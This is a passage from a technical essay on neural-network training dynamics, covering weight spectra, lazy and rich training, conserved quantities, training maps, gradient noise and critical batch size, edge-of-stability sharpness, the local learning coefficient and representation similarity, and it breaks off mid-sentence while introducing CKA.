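In the linear network, the modes' directions stay fixed while the singular values grow. Language models seem to do nearly the reverse for most of their training. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two GPT-2 models and two LLaMA models, with between 124 million and 2 billion weights. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, to compare the shape of the spectrum regardless of its overall size. In the smallest model, this shape changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. After that, the change per step dropped from a peak of about 0.01 to about 0.0001, and the loss began a long, slow decline. The weights were still far from their final values. If a matrix changes by more than a scale factor while its spectrum keeps the same shape, its singular vectors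 must be turning. Much of the later learning therefore involves changes in direction, which the spectrum doesn't record.

The comparison behind this result somewhat overstates how close each checkpoint's spectrum was to the final one. Zhang and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. Singular values are never negative, so any two spectra are fairly similar on this measure. Even the spectrum of a large random square matrix has a cosine of about 0.85 with a completely flat one. The drop in the change per step is better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues saw it with several learning-rate schedules and two optimisers.

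They suggest that the shape of the spectrum settles because the weights keep growing, so a step of a given size changes them by an ever smaller proportion. Their proof covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and it assumes that the norms rise at every step, which may not hold in larger models. *Diffract* (2026), which examines language models with 1 to 13 billion weights, reports that weight norms peaked at around 100 billion training tokens and then fell. It also reports that the spectra begin as those of random matrices and develop a long tail of large singular values. It concludes that this tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance, which is a reason not to treat any one spectral shape as a sign of quality.

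Averages over a whole model can also hide differences between layers. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares finished language models and finds that the attention output matrices are larger in late layers, where a few directions also make up more of their spectrum.

### Lazy and rich training

Saxe and colleagues' network has to change its small starting weights by many times their original size before it learns anything. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) described the opposite case, which they called lazy training, where a network fits its data while its weights hardly move. Training in which the weights move substantially and the network forms new features is now usually called rich.

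The difference comes down to scale. Suppose that the network's output is multiplied by a constant α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to change the output by the required amount. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for a network whose output starts at zero, the distance the weights travel in a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Over such a short distance the gradients barely change either, so the network behaves like its straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ(0):

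f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ(0)) + ∇f(x; θ(0)) · (θ − θ(0)).

This is linear in the weights, and mathematicians understand linear models well. (Very wide networks can become lazy without anyone choosing a large α, which has made the case important to theorists.)

Simon and colleagues repeated a small experiment from Chizat and colleagues' paper that makes the difference visible. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons supplies the right answers for inputs with two coordinates. Each of its neurons responds most strongly to one direction in the plane. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to copy it, and its output is

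(α/200) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ is the pair of weights leading into neuron i and aᵢ is the weight leading out. Because each wᵢ is a point in the plane, its path during training can be drawn. With α = 0.1 the students' points travelled outward and gathered along the teacher's three directions. With α = 30 they stayed almost where they had started, although the loss fell.

In the original version, with 20 student neurons and 15 training examples, the rich and the lazy student both reached nearly zero training loss, but only the rich student had found the teacher's directions. We can tell the two apart by how far their weights moved from the start, but not by their training loss. The difference also affects how well they do on new examples. When Chizat and colleagues used inputs with 100 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, the test loss rose as they increased the scale of the starting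 weights, until it levelled off at exactly the loss of the straight-line approximation.

They then tested whether lazy training explains why practical image classifiers work well. They trained wide versions of two standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, once normally and once with α = 10,000,000 to make training lazy. The normally trained networks classified 89.7% and 91.0% of test pictures correctly, while the lazily trained ones classified 61.7% and 56.7% correctly. The lazy results are worse than those of older methods that do not learn features, which reach 82% to 84%.

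Part of this gap is a failure of optimisation, since the lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% right on their own training pictures. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4% on the test. The results still make it very unlikely that good image classifiers are lazy. Networks may be lazy during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model a little more on a new task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the straight-line approximation during this stage.

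A small change in the weights doesn't by itself prove that training was lazy, because what counts as small depends on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Chizat and colleagues also measured the share of ReLU neurons that switched on for the same inputs before and after training, which was 100% in the lazy versions of the wide networks.

### Quantities that gradient flow holds constant

Under the two-weight equations, the difference w₁² − w₂² also never changes. Since w₁ changes at the rate w₂(s − a) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a), the squares w₁² and w₂² both change at the rate 2w₁w₂(s − a). Physicists would call the difference a conserved quantity, like energy. It is conserved because of a symmetry in the network, whose output stays the same if w₁ is multiplied by some number and w₂ is divided by the same number. In physics, Noether's theorem links symmetries with conserved quantities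 in much the same way.

The gap affects how the network learns. Writing d for its value, the speed of learning becomes

da/dt = √(d² + 4a²) × (s − a).

With d = 0, this is the S-shaped case. With d = 10 and s = 1, the square root stays between 10 and 10.2, so the plateau disappears and the mode reaches halfway at t ≈ 0.07 instead of 3.45. The large weight moves only from 3.16 to 3.18, and nearly all the learning happens in the small one. Two networks can therefore start with the same output and target, but one will learn in the rich way and the other in the lazy way because their starting weights are divided differently between the layers.

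Larger networks have conserved quantities of the same kind. In a two-layer linear network, the whole matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant, as Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) explain in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*. In a two-layer ReLU network, the sum of squared outgoing weights minus the sum of squared incoming weights stays constant for each hidden neuron. Adding these differences up over neurons gives a rule for deep networks. Medeiros (2026) states in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* that in ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms, the L − 1 differences between the squared norms of neighbouring layers all stay constant.

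*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) strictly defines a conserved quantity as one that stays constant for every dataset and every starting point. Such a quantity depends on the network's design and not on what the network learns. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré developed a method for counting the conserved quantities of a given design. They also note that conservation laws hold exactly only for gradient flow, while real training takes steps of finite size.

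The two-weight network shows how a finite step breaks the law. After one step of gradient descent, the new gap is exactly

(w₁² − w₂²) × (1 − η²(s − a)²).

If w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and s = 4, the gap is 3.75 and the error is 3. A step with η = 0.01 then multiplies the gap by 0.9991, reducing it to about 3.747. Each step shrinks the gap by an amount of order η², but a smaller learning rate also means more steps in the same training time, so the total drift should be roughly proportional to η. Medeiros found roughly this relationship for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.

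The drift grows when the learning rate is high enough to make the weights oscillate along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis show that in the two-weight network these oscillations bring the layers closer to balance. When the oscillations die out, the gap between the layers becomes fixed again, usually before it reaches zero.

In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues tested such corrections on a full-sized network. (Daniel Kunin later co-wrote the paper that named learning mechanics.) They used VGG-16, an image classifier with well over ten million weights, and trained it for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet. Their formulas include weight decay as well as finite steps, and one of them explains what drives the norm of a neuron's weights when the network uses batch normalisation. This operation rescales each neuron's input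 to a standard mean and spread, so the overall size of the weights w leading into the neuron has no effect on the output. The gradient g must then be perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem every finite step makes w slightly longer. Weight decay, with strength λ, makes it shorter:

d‖w‖²/dt = −2λ‖w‖² + η‖g‖².

When the two effects cancel, the norm stops changing, but the weights keep turning by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. For a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001, that is about a quarter of a degree. A flat norm in such a network therefore doesn't mean that training has finished.

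The formulas matched the measured curves almost perfectly, and they cover 12,751 separate combinations of weights in the version with batch normalisation. Most of them can't be computed before training, however. The equation above, for example, includes the size of the gradient, which Kunin and colleagues had to record during the run. Only one family of formulas can be computed in advance. Adding the same constant to every score in a classifier's last layer doesn't change the resulting probabilities, so certain sums of that layer's weights, which have no influence on the network's answers, shrink by the factor e^(−λt) whatever the data.

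### Maps of training

Exact laws cover few of the quantities that researchers would like to understand. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for statistical patterns across many training runs on the same task. For every checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, including norms and the means and variances of the weights and singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, that each state has its own typical values of the statistics, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitting procedure infers the states from the data. They call the resulting diagram a training map, with each state drawn as a point and each observed move as an arrow.

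Hu and colleagues first repeated the modular addition experiment from the grokking research with 40 seeds. Some runs generalised thousands of epochs earlier than others, and the map showed several routes from the starting state to the low-loss state. The quickest runs went there directly, and their weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the way. Slower runs passed through other states after their norm had fallen by too little (0.59) or too much (2.08). The researchers call a state a detour if some runs skip it and if time spent there is correlated with slower learning.

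All 40 runs of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 dataset followed a single line of states. The contrast with the arithmetic network came from the design of the networks, not the tasks. When the researchers removed batch normalisation and the shortcut connections between layers from ResNet18, its map forked. Of the 40 runs, 29 took an arrow associated with reaching the target accuracy after about 3,530 steps on average, and 12 took one associated with about 7,260 (one run took both). When the researchers added normalisation to the arithmetic network and used smaller batches, it learned around 30 times faster and its map became a line. Because they changed the networks rather than only observing them, this is good evidence that forks reflect unstable training, though it does not show that the detour states themselves cause the delay.

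Hu and colleagues also used the share of time a run spent in each state to estimate when it would reach the target accuracy. The estimates accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation between runs for the three tasks with forked maps, but less than 10% for the unmodified image classifiers. The high figures are partly circular, because a run that spends longer in the early states necessarily learns later. The researchers say they were not forecasting, since they used the complete run.

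### Fifty language models and two failures

*PolyPythias* applies the same method to its 50 language models, ten each with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Its hidden Markov models have five states. At the four smaller sizes, every run went through the states in order, and runs of the same size changed state at similar steps. For example, the 160-million-weight models last changed state at about step 100,000, give or take 1,600. Some of this regularity may come from the learning rate, which followed the same schedule in every run.

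In two runs of the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, the loss spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. Only their maps contained forks, with returns to an earlier state. Their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their accuracy did. Both runs entered the third state too early and then missed the next change, in which the norm and variance of the weights normally fall. Instead, they moved to a state with a larger top singular value and more widely spread singular values. The spread then collapsed as accuracy dropped. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, so the study cannot show which one caused the problem.

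These are the clearest signs of trouble that weight statistics have given in language models, but they were identified only in hindsight. The time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410-million-weight runs. That regression used five inputs and only ten runs, and its result mostly reflects how the states separate two failed runs, which were far from the rest, from eight ordinary ones. At model sizes where no run failed, the figure ranged from 75% for the smallest models to 3% for those with 160 million weights.

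A more useful result is that maps can carry over between model sizes. Hidden Markov models fitted only to the runs with 31, 70 or 160 million weights also picked out the two failures among the largest models, although the one fitted to the smallest models did not. A developer could in principle learn the signs of instability from runs of smaller models. But to predict a run's final accuracy, the researchers needed data from at least its first 120,000 steps out of 143,000, or 84% of the run, so stopping at that point would save little computing time.

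### One number per epoch

The maps depend on 14 statistics chosen in advance. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, used no such statistics and reduced all the weights to one number per epoch. They trained a network with about 50,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, then computed the distance between the weights at every pair of epochs. Multidimensional scaling, a standard procedure, placed the epochs along a line so that the gaps between them matched these distances as closely as possible. Each epoch's number is its position on this line.

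Such a drastic reduction might have destroyed everything of interest, so they tested it on a property they had already measured in the full weights, namely how quickly two almost identical runs drift apart. They copied a network's starting weights, changed each by at most 0.00000001 and trained both networks on the same data. At a learning rate of 10, which is very high but suited this small network, the distance between the two runs grew exponentially for about 30 epochs before levelling off. The single numbers showed the same growth as the full weights, and across learning rates it began at about the same point. When the distance levelled off also correlated moderately (0.69) with when the two networks' accuracies stopped moving together.

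The network learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the rate at which nearly all starting points became sensitive to tiny changes. Two successful runs of such a network can end with quite different weights, even if they use the same seed and differ only by a rounding error. Comparing the runs weight by weight is then pointless, but statistics such as norms and spectra may still agree.

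The single number has its own drawbacks. Unlike a norm, it has no meaning outside its run, and it can't be computed during training because each epoch's position depends partly on later epochs. Jiménez-González and colleagues computed every gradient on the full training set, which removes the noise that batches add. Nobody has yet shown that one number is enough for a network with billions of weights.

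## What do gradients and the curvature of the loss show?

Norms and spectra describe a network's weights at one moment. The gradient shows where the next step will take them, and the curvature of the loss determines whether that step is small enough to lower the loss or so large that it overshoots.

### The gradient norm and loss spikes

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and recording it takes almost no extra compute. Developers of large language models watch it mainly for signs of a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss like the ones in the two failed PolyPythias runs.

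The gradient norm can show a problem earlier than the loss. Suppose the weights have drifted a distance x up the side of a valley with curvature S. This adds ½Sx² to the loss and a component of length Sx to the gradient. With S = 100 and x = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.005, while the new component of the gradient has length 1. If the loss was 3 and the gradient norm was 0.5, the loss rises by less than 0.2%, too little to notice on a noisy curve, while the norm more than doubles to about 1.1.

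A large gradient is not always a warning, though, because a batch of unusual text can produce one and the next batch may be ordinary. Developers often clip gradients, which means shortening any gradient above a chosen length without changing its direction. Clipping limits the harm a single step can do, but it doesn't make the loss surface less steep.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

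A batch gives only an estimate of the full gradient, so part of every step is random. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses the size of this random part to work out how large a batch is worth using. Developers can split a large batch among many processors and finish training in fewer steps, but beyond some size the extra examples add little.

Write G for the gradient over all the data, H for the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), and Σ for the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B. After one step with learning rate ε, the expected loss is approximately

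L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The second term is the progress the step makes. The third is what curvature takes back, and noise makes it larger. (The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.) Choosing the best ε for each batch size gives an improvement of

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + N/B), where N = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

N is the gradient noise scale. If the loss curved equally in every direction, the Hessian H would cancel and N would become tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. Researchers usually measure this simpler ratio because it doesn't require the Hessian.

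Suppose that |G|² is 4 and the variances add up to 4,000, so the noise scale is 1,000. A batch of 100 examples then gives 9% of the greatest possible progress per step, a batch of 1,000 gives 50%, and a batch of 10,000 gives 91%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples takes ten times as much computation per step for less than twice the progress.

Applied to a whole run, the same reasoning predicts a critical batch size close to the average noise scale. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction on eight tasks, from recognising digits to playing Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to the right order of magnitude. It also explained why image classifiers could use batches of tens of thousands while the Dota agent could use millions. The noise scale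 grew as the loss fell.

OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentions the method, but the method rests on assumptions that language models violate. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers use Adam, and that the simpler ratio also assumes equal curvature in every direction. They measured the critical batch size directly. They started several copies of the run from a checkpoint with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and trained each copy on 2 billion tokens. The critical size was the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches.

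They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. In both, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. Its curve had roughly the right shape for the smaller model but not for the larger one, so multiplying it by a constant would not correct it.

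Merrill and colleagues then trained a new 1-billion-weight model, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43% fewer gradient steps. They had used measurements from one run's checkpoints to improve the next run, which researchers have not done with most internal signals. The method still involves some judgement, since the tolerance of 0.01 was arbitrary and a copy that catches up within 2 billion tokens might fall behind later.

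The noise scale still describes the gradient correctly. Whatever optimiser the developer uses, the simpler ratio divided by the batch size gives the expected squared error of a batch gradient relative to |G|². The failure comes from using the noise scale to choose a batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats it as a useful intuition for where larger batches stop helping, rather than an exact estimate.

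### Sharpness and the limit 2/η

For a single weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss, the rate at which the slope changes. With many weights, curvature depends on the direction you move in. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most strongly, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers don't write it out. They instead multiply it by a vector, which takes only a little more work than computing a gradient, and repeat the multiplication until the vector settles in the sharpest direction.

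Sharpness matters because it limits the learning rate. Take the simplest valley, L = ½Sx², whose slope at x is Sx. One step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)·x(t).

Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηS. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the curvature S must be below 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom each time. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the error is left. A curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times as large as at the start.

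The one-weight network with the loss (6 − 2w)² fits this rule. The second derivative of the loss is 8. At a learning rate of 0.05, the curvature limit is 40, so training converged. At a rate of 0.3, the limit is only 6.7, so the first step overshot the minimum and raised the loss.

In a valley with many dimensions, gradient descent moves along each eigenvector of the Hessian as if in a separate one-dimensional valley, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the whole run diverge. According to textbook theory, the learning rate should therefore be low enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout training.

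### Training at the edge of stability

Neural networks can train even when the sharpness exceeds the limit of 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked the sharpness while computing every gradient on the full training set, which removes batch noise. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction in growing swings, as the simple valley predicts. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike.

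In the simple valley, training would diverge at that point, but this run recovered. The sharpness stayed at or just over 200 for the rest of training, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over the long run. The researchers called the steady rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. Others had seen parts of this before, and a 2020 paper by Stanisław Jastrzębski and co-authors had more or less conjectured it.

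Another run showed that the learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. The researchers trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at 300, so only the learning rate had been holding it at 200.

Avoiding the edge altogether would take many more training steps. Along the path of gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG image classifier trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the edge throughout would thus require a learning rate of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

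The pattern held for many kinds of network, including a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. With momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, the sharpness levelled off at the higher limit that theory gives for that method. But sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with the cross-entropy loss it usually drops near the end of training.

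The two-weight network that Saxe and colleagues solved shows progressive sharpening. Its loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². If the weights are equal and a is their product, the sharpness is s − a until a reaches s/2, and 3a − s after that. For s = 4, the sharpness falls from 4 to 2 and then rises to 8 as the network learns. Simon and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, but that nobody has a quantitative explanation for it in realistic networks.

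### How an unstable run steadies itself

The plateau is better understood than the rise. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained it by expanding the loss one order further than optimisation theory usually does. Let u be the sharpest direction, and suppose that the weights have swung a distance x along it. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xS·u + ½x²∇S.

The middle term causes the swinging. Its pushes largely cancel over time because x changes sign at every step. In the last term, ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest, and x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the swing.

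Two equations capture the cycle. Write y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, α for the strength with which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β for the squared length of ∇S. Then

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy)·x(t) and y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²).

While the swings are small, y rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, the swings grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When y drops below zero, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, these are the equations biologists use for predators and prey, with the swings as the predator.

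The same feedback occurs in the two-weight network. With s = 1, the bottom of its valley is the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The sharpness there is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest, at 2, where the weights are equal. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis showed that swinging across the valley brings the two weights closer to balance. This lowers the sharpness at the bottom.

Gradient descent at the edge therefore behaves as if it were lowering the loss under the constraint that the sharpness not exceed 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that its actual path stays close to the path of this constrained problem, under conditions that they checked in experiments. One condition is that only one direction is unstable at a time.

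### Averaging out the swings

In practice, several directions often become unstable together, and their swings influence one another in ways that may be chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) takes a simpler approach, predicting the average path instead of each swing.

Averaging the three-term gradient removes the middle term, because x averages to zero, but not the last one, because x² does not. With one unstable direction, the average path obeys

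dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average of x². The equation leaves σ² open, but only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, namely 2α/β. Substituting it gives a smooth curve, the central flow. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

The team ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting weights. They used six architectures, including a convolutional network, two kinds of transformer and the sequence model Mamba, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The central flow's weights generally stayed close to those of gradient descent, whereas gradient flow, which has no sharpness term, drifted far away after training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings in each unstable direction and the smoothed loss curve. Because these predictions are numerical and concern nonlinear networks,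 they are some of the best evidence that parts of training follow simple laws.

A high gradient norm doesn't mean fast progress. At the edge of stability, the squared gradient norm was much larger along the optimizer's actual path than along the central flow, because most of the gradient pointed across the valley, and the resulting movements cancelled out over the following steps. The loss along the central flow never rises, so it measures progress that the jagged training loss curve hides.

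The match got worse at higher learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with components that have a kink, such as ReLU. It was also less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the team could not explain why. The derivation is informal, so it relies on these experiments for support. Computing the flow requires repeatedly finding the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and third derivatives of the loss. This takes far more compute than the training run it predicts, which limits the method to small networks. The analysis covers RMSProp, a relative of Adam without momentum, but not Adam itself.

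### What changes with small batches

The central flow also covers only full-batch training, which almost nobody uses. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that with small batches the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, though smaller batches and larger steps both keep it lower. A plateau below 2/η is therefore hard to interpret, because the run may be far from instability or batch noise may be holding the sharpness down.

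Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle. Each step in such a run follows the gradient g of one batch, so they measured the curvature that the batch's own loss has along that gradient. If H_B is the Hessian of the batch loss and E is the average over batches, then

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²].

In image classifiers trained with many learning rates (η) and batch sizes, this number rose to 2/η and stayed there, while ordinary sharpness leveled off at a lower value.

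They also separated two kinds of oscillation that look alike on a loss curve. Batch noise makes the weights fluctuate even where the curvature is low, whereas steep curvature makes them overshoot. To tell the two apart, they increased the learning rate or reduced the batch size mid-run. If batch sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, the oscillation only became somewhat larger. Once it had, the same change drove the weights out of the valley and the loss rose sharply. Oscillation alone is therefore a poor sign that a run has reached this limit, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns.

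Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explained why ordinary sharpness stays lower. Batch noise keeps adding to the swings along the sharpest direction, and larger swings push the sharpness down harder. The balance between noise, sharpening and self-stabilisation leaves the sharpness below 2/η by approximately

ηβσ_u² / (4α),

where σ_u² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction. Halving the batch size doubles this variance, so if α and β stay the same it also doubles the gap. With the full dataset as the batch, the variance is zero and the old limit returns. The formula agreed with measurements on several kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier. It inherits the assumption of a single unstable direction, and α and β have to come from the run itself.

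### Two sharpness values for the same function

The main objection to sharpness is that it depends on which weights a network uses to compute a function, as well as on the function itself. In the earlier two-weight network, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so the network gives the same output for every input. But the sharpness, w₁² + w₂², is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron can also change the sharpness without changing the output. Laurent Dinh and co-authors used this rescaling in 2017 to argue that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one.

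The objection does not apply when sharpness is used as a signal of stability, because gradient descent, like sharpness, depends on how the network stores its function. At η = 0.05, the limit on sharpness is 40, so a run can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), even though the network computes the same function at both points. Cohen and colleagues used sharpness only in this sense and explicitly claimed no connection with generalisation.

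The case for using sharpness to predict how well a network will do on new data is weaker. It starts from an old observation that small batches tend to produce both flatter minima and better test results. Andreyev and Beneventano cite many such studies, along with training methods that deliberately seek flat regions and perform well. But batch size changes many things about a run at once, so flatness and good test results may both be effects of the same cause. Methods that seek flat regions are better evidence because they act on flatness directly, though they also change the path of training in other ways.

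One reply to the objection is to correct the measure for scale by multiplying each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. In the example, all four entries of the corrected matrix equal 1 at both points, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both and the paradox disappears. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and co-authors tested corrected sharpness measures of this kind on image classifiers and language models, and found that they did not correlate well with generalisation. The measures correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. Sharper networks sometimes did better on data unlike the training set.

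The dispute does not settle why the learning rate affects what a network learns. Simon and colleagues argue that many side effects of the learning rate and batch size come from the pressure they put on curvature, and that it remains to be explained how lower curvature changes the finished network. The central flow cannot explain this, because it treats the loss as a black box and does not describe layers, features or data.

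### The local learning coefficient

Sharpness describes curvature in one direction at one point, whereas developmental interpretability, a research programme that grew out of mechanistic interpretability, uses a measure of the whole region around the weights. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The programme aims to explain training as a sequence of transitions between regions of different shape. Simon and colleagues think it has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools.

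The measure is called the local learning coefficient, λ. Start from a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. They fill a certain volume, V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

(Some minima add a logarithmic factor.) For one weight with the loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. For the loss w⁴, it runs from −ε^¼ to ε^¼, so λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 and the second only by a factor of 10. A low λ means a large share of nearby weight settings have a loss almost as low as the minimum. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. Any direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ, so 2λ works as a count of the weights that matter.

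The rescaling objection does not apply to this count. Near both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the region of low loss is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip is about seven times narrower at the second point, but its width shrinks in proportion to √ε at both. The coefficient λ depends only on this rate of shrinking, so it is ½ at both points.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimate, which Edmund Lau and co-authors introduced in 2023, samples weights around a checkpoint w* and compares their loss with the loss at w* itself:

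λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The sampler takes gradient steps with added random noise, and a pull towards w* keeps it nearby. The two simple losses show why this works. If a = nβ and the sampler picks each w with probability proportional to e^(−a × loss), the average loss is 1/(2a) for w² and 1/(4a) for w⁴. Multiplying by a gives the correct values, ½ and ¼.

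Jesse Hoogland and co-authors followed this estimate through training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025). They studied a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and a small transformer that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They divided each run into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off or changed direction, and checked separately what the model had learned in each stage. The language model first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer common phrases. In the next two stages it formed the attention heads that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The estimate mostly rose as the loss fell, which fits the idea that the model was using more of its weights, though the estimate dipped slightly in one stage.

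The match is informative because the stage boundaries came from the geometry of the loss, not the skills. But it was found after the fact, and a researcher who examines enough behaviours will find one that changes in almost any stretch of early training. Results from two small models also can't show whether the coefficient would identify important changes in a large model, where thousands of skills develop at overlapping times.

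The estimate can also be unreliable. The theory assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than w*, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative, even though the quantity being estimated, the rate at which a volume shrinks, can't be negative. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings, such as its step size, the number of samples and the strength of the pull towards w*.

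The pull can bring the rescaling problem back. For the two-weight network, let nβ be 100 and let the pull add 50 times the squared distance from w* to the exponent. The estimate is then about 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although the true coefficient is ½ at both. The pull matters more where the valley is gentle, so the estimate depends partly on sharpness, which doesn't affect the exact coefficient. A weaker pull reduces this error but lets the sampler move into regions unrelated to the checkpoint. Lau and co-authors recovered the known coefficients of large linear networks, so the method can work well with suitable settings. For a transformer, nobody knows the true value, so researchers have to compare checkpoints under identical settings, where a change in sharpness can still be mistaken for a change in λ.

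## What do a network's internal representations show?

A network's representations are the activations that inputs produce in each layer. They show how the network treats one picture differently from another, which norms, gradients and curvature don't. A layer with 1,000 neurons turns every input into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these points move as the network trains.

### Comparing two sets of activations

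Neuron 12 in one training run has no special connection with neuron 12 in another, so two networks are hard to compare neuron by neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead compares how each network represents inputs relative to one another. If both networks place pictures 3 and 8 close together and picture 5 far away, their representations are alike, however the neurons are numbered.

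The measure they recommended is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Feed the same n inputs to both networks and write the activations as two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Subtract the average from each column so that it sums to zero. Then

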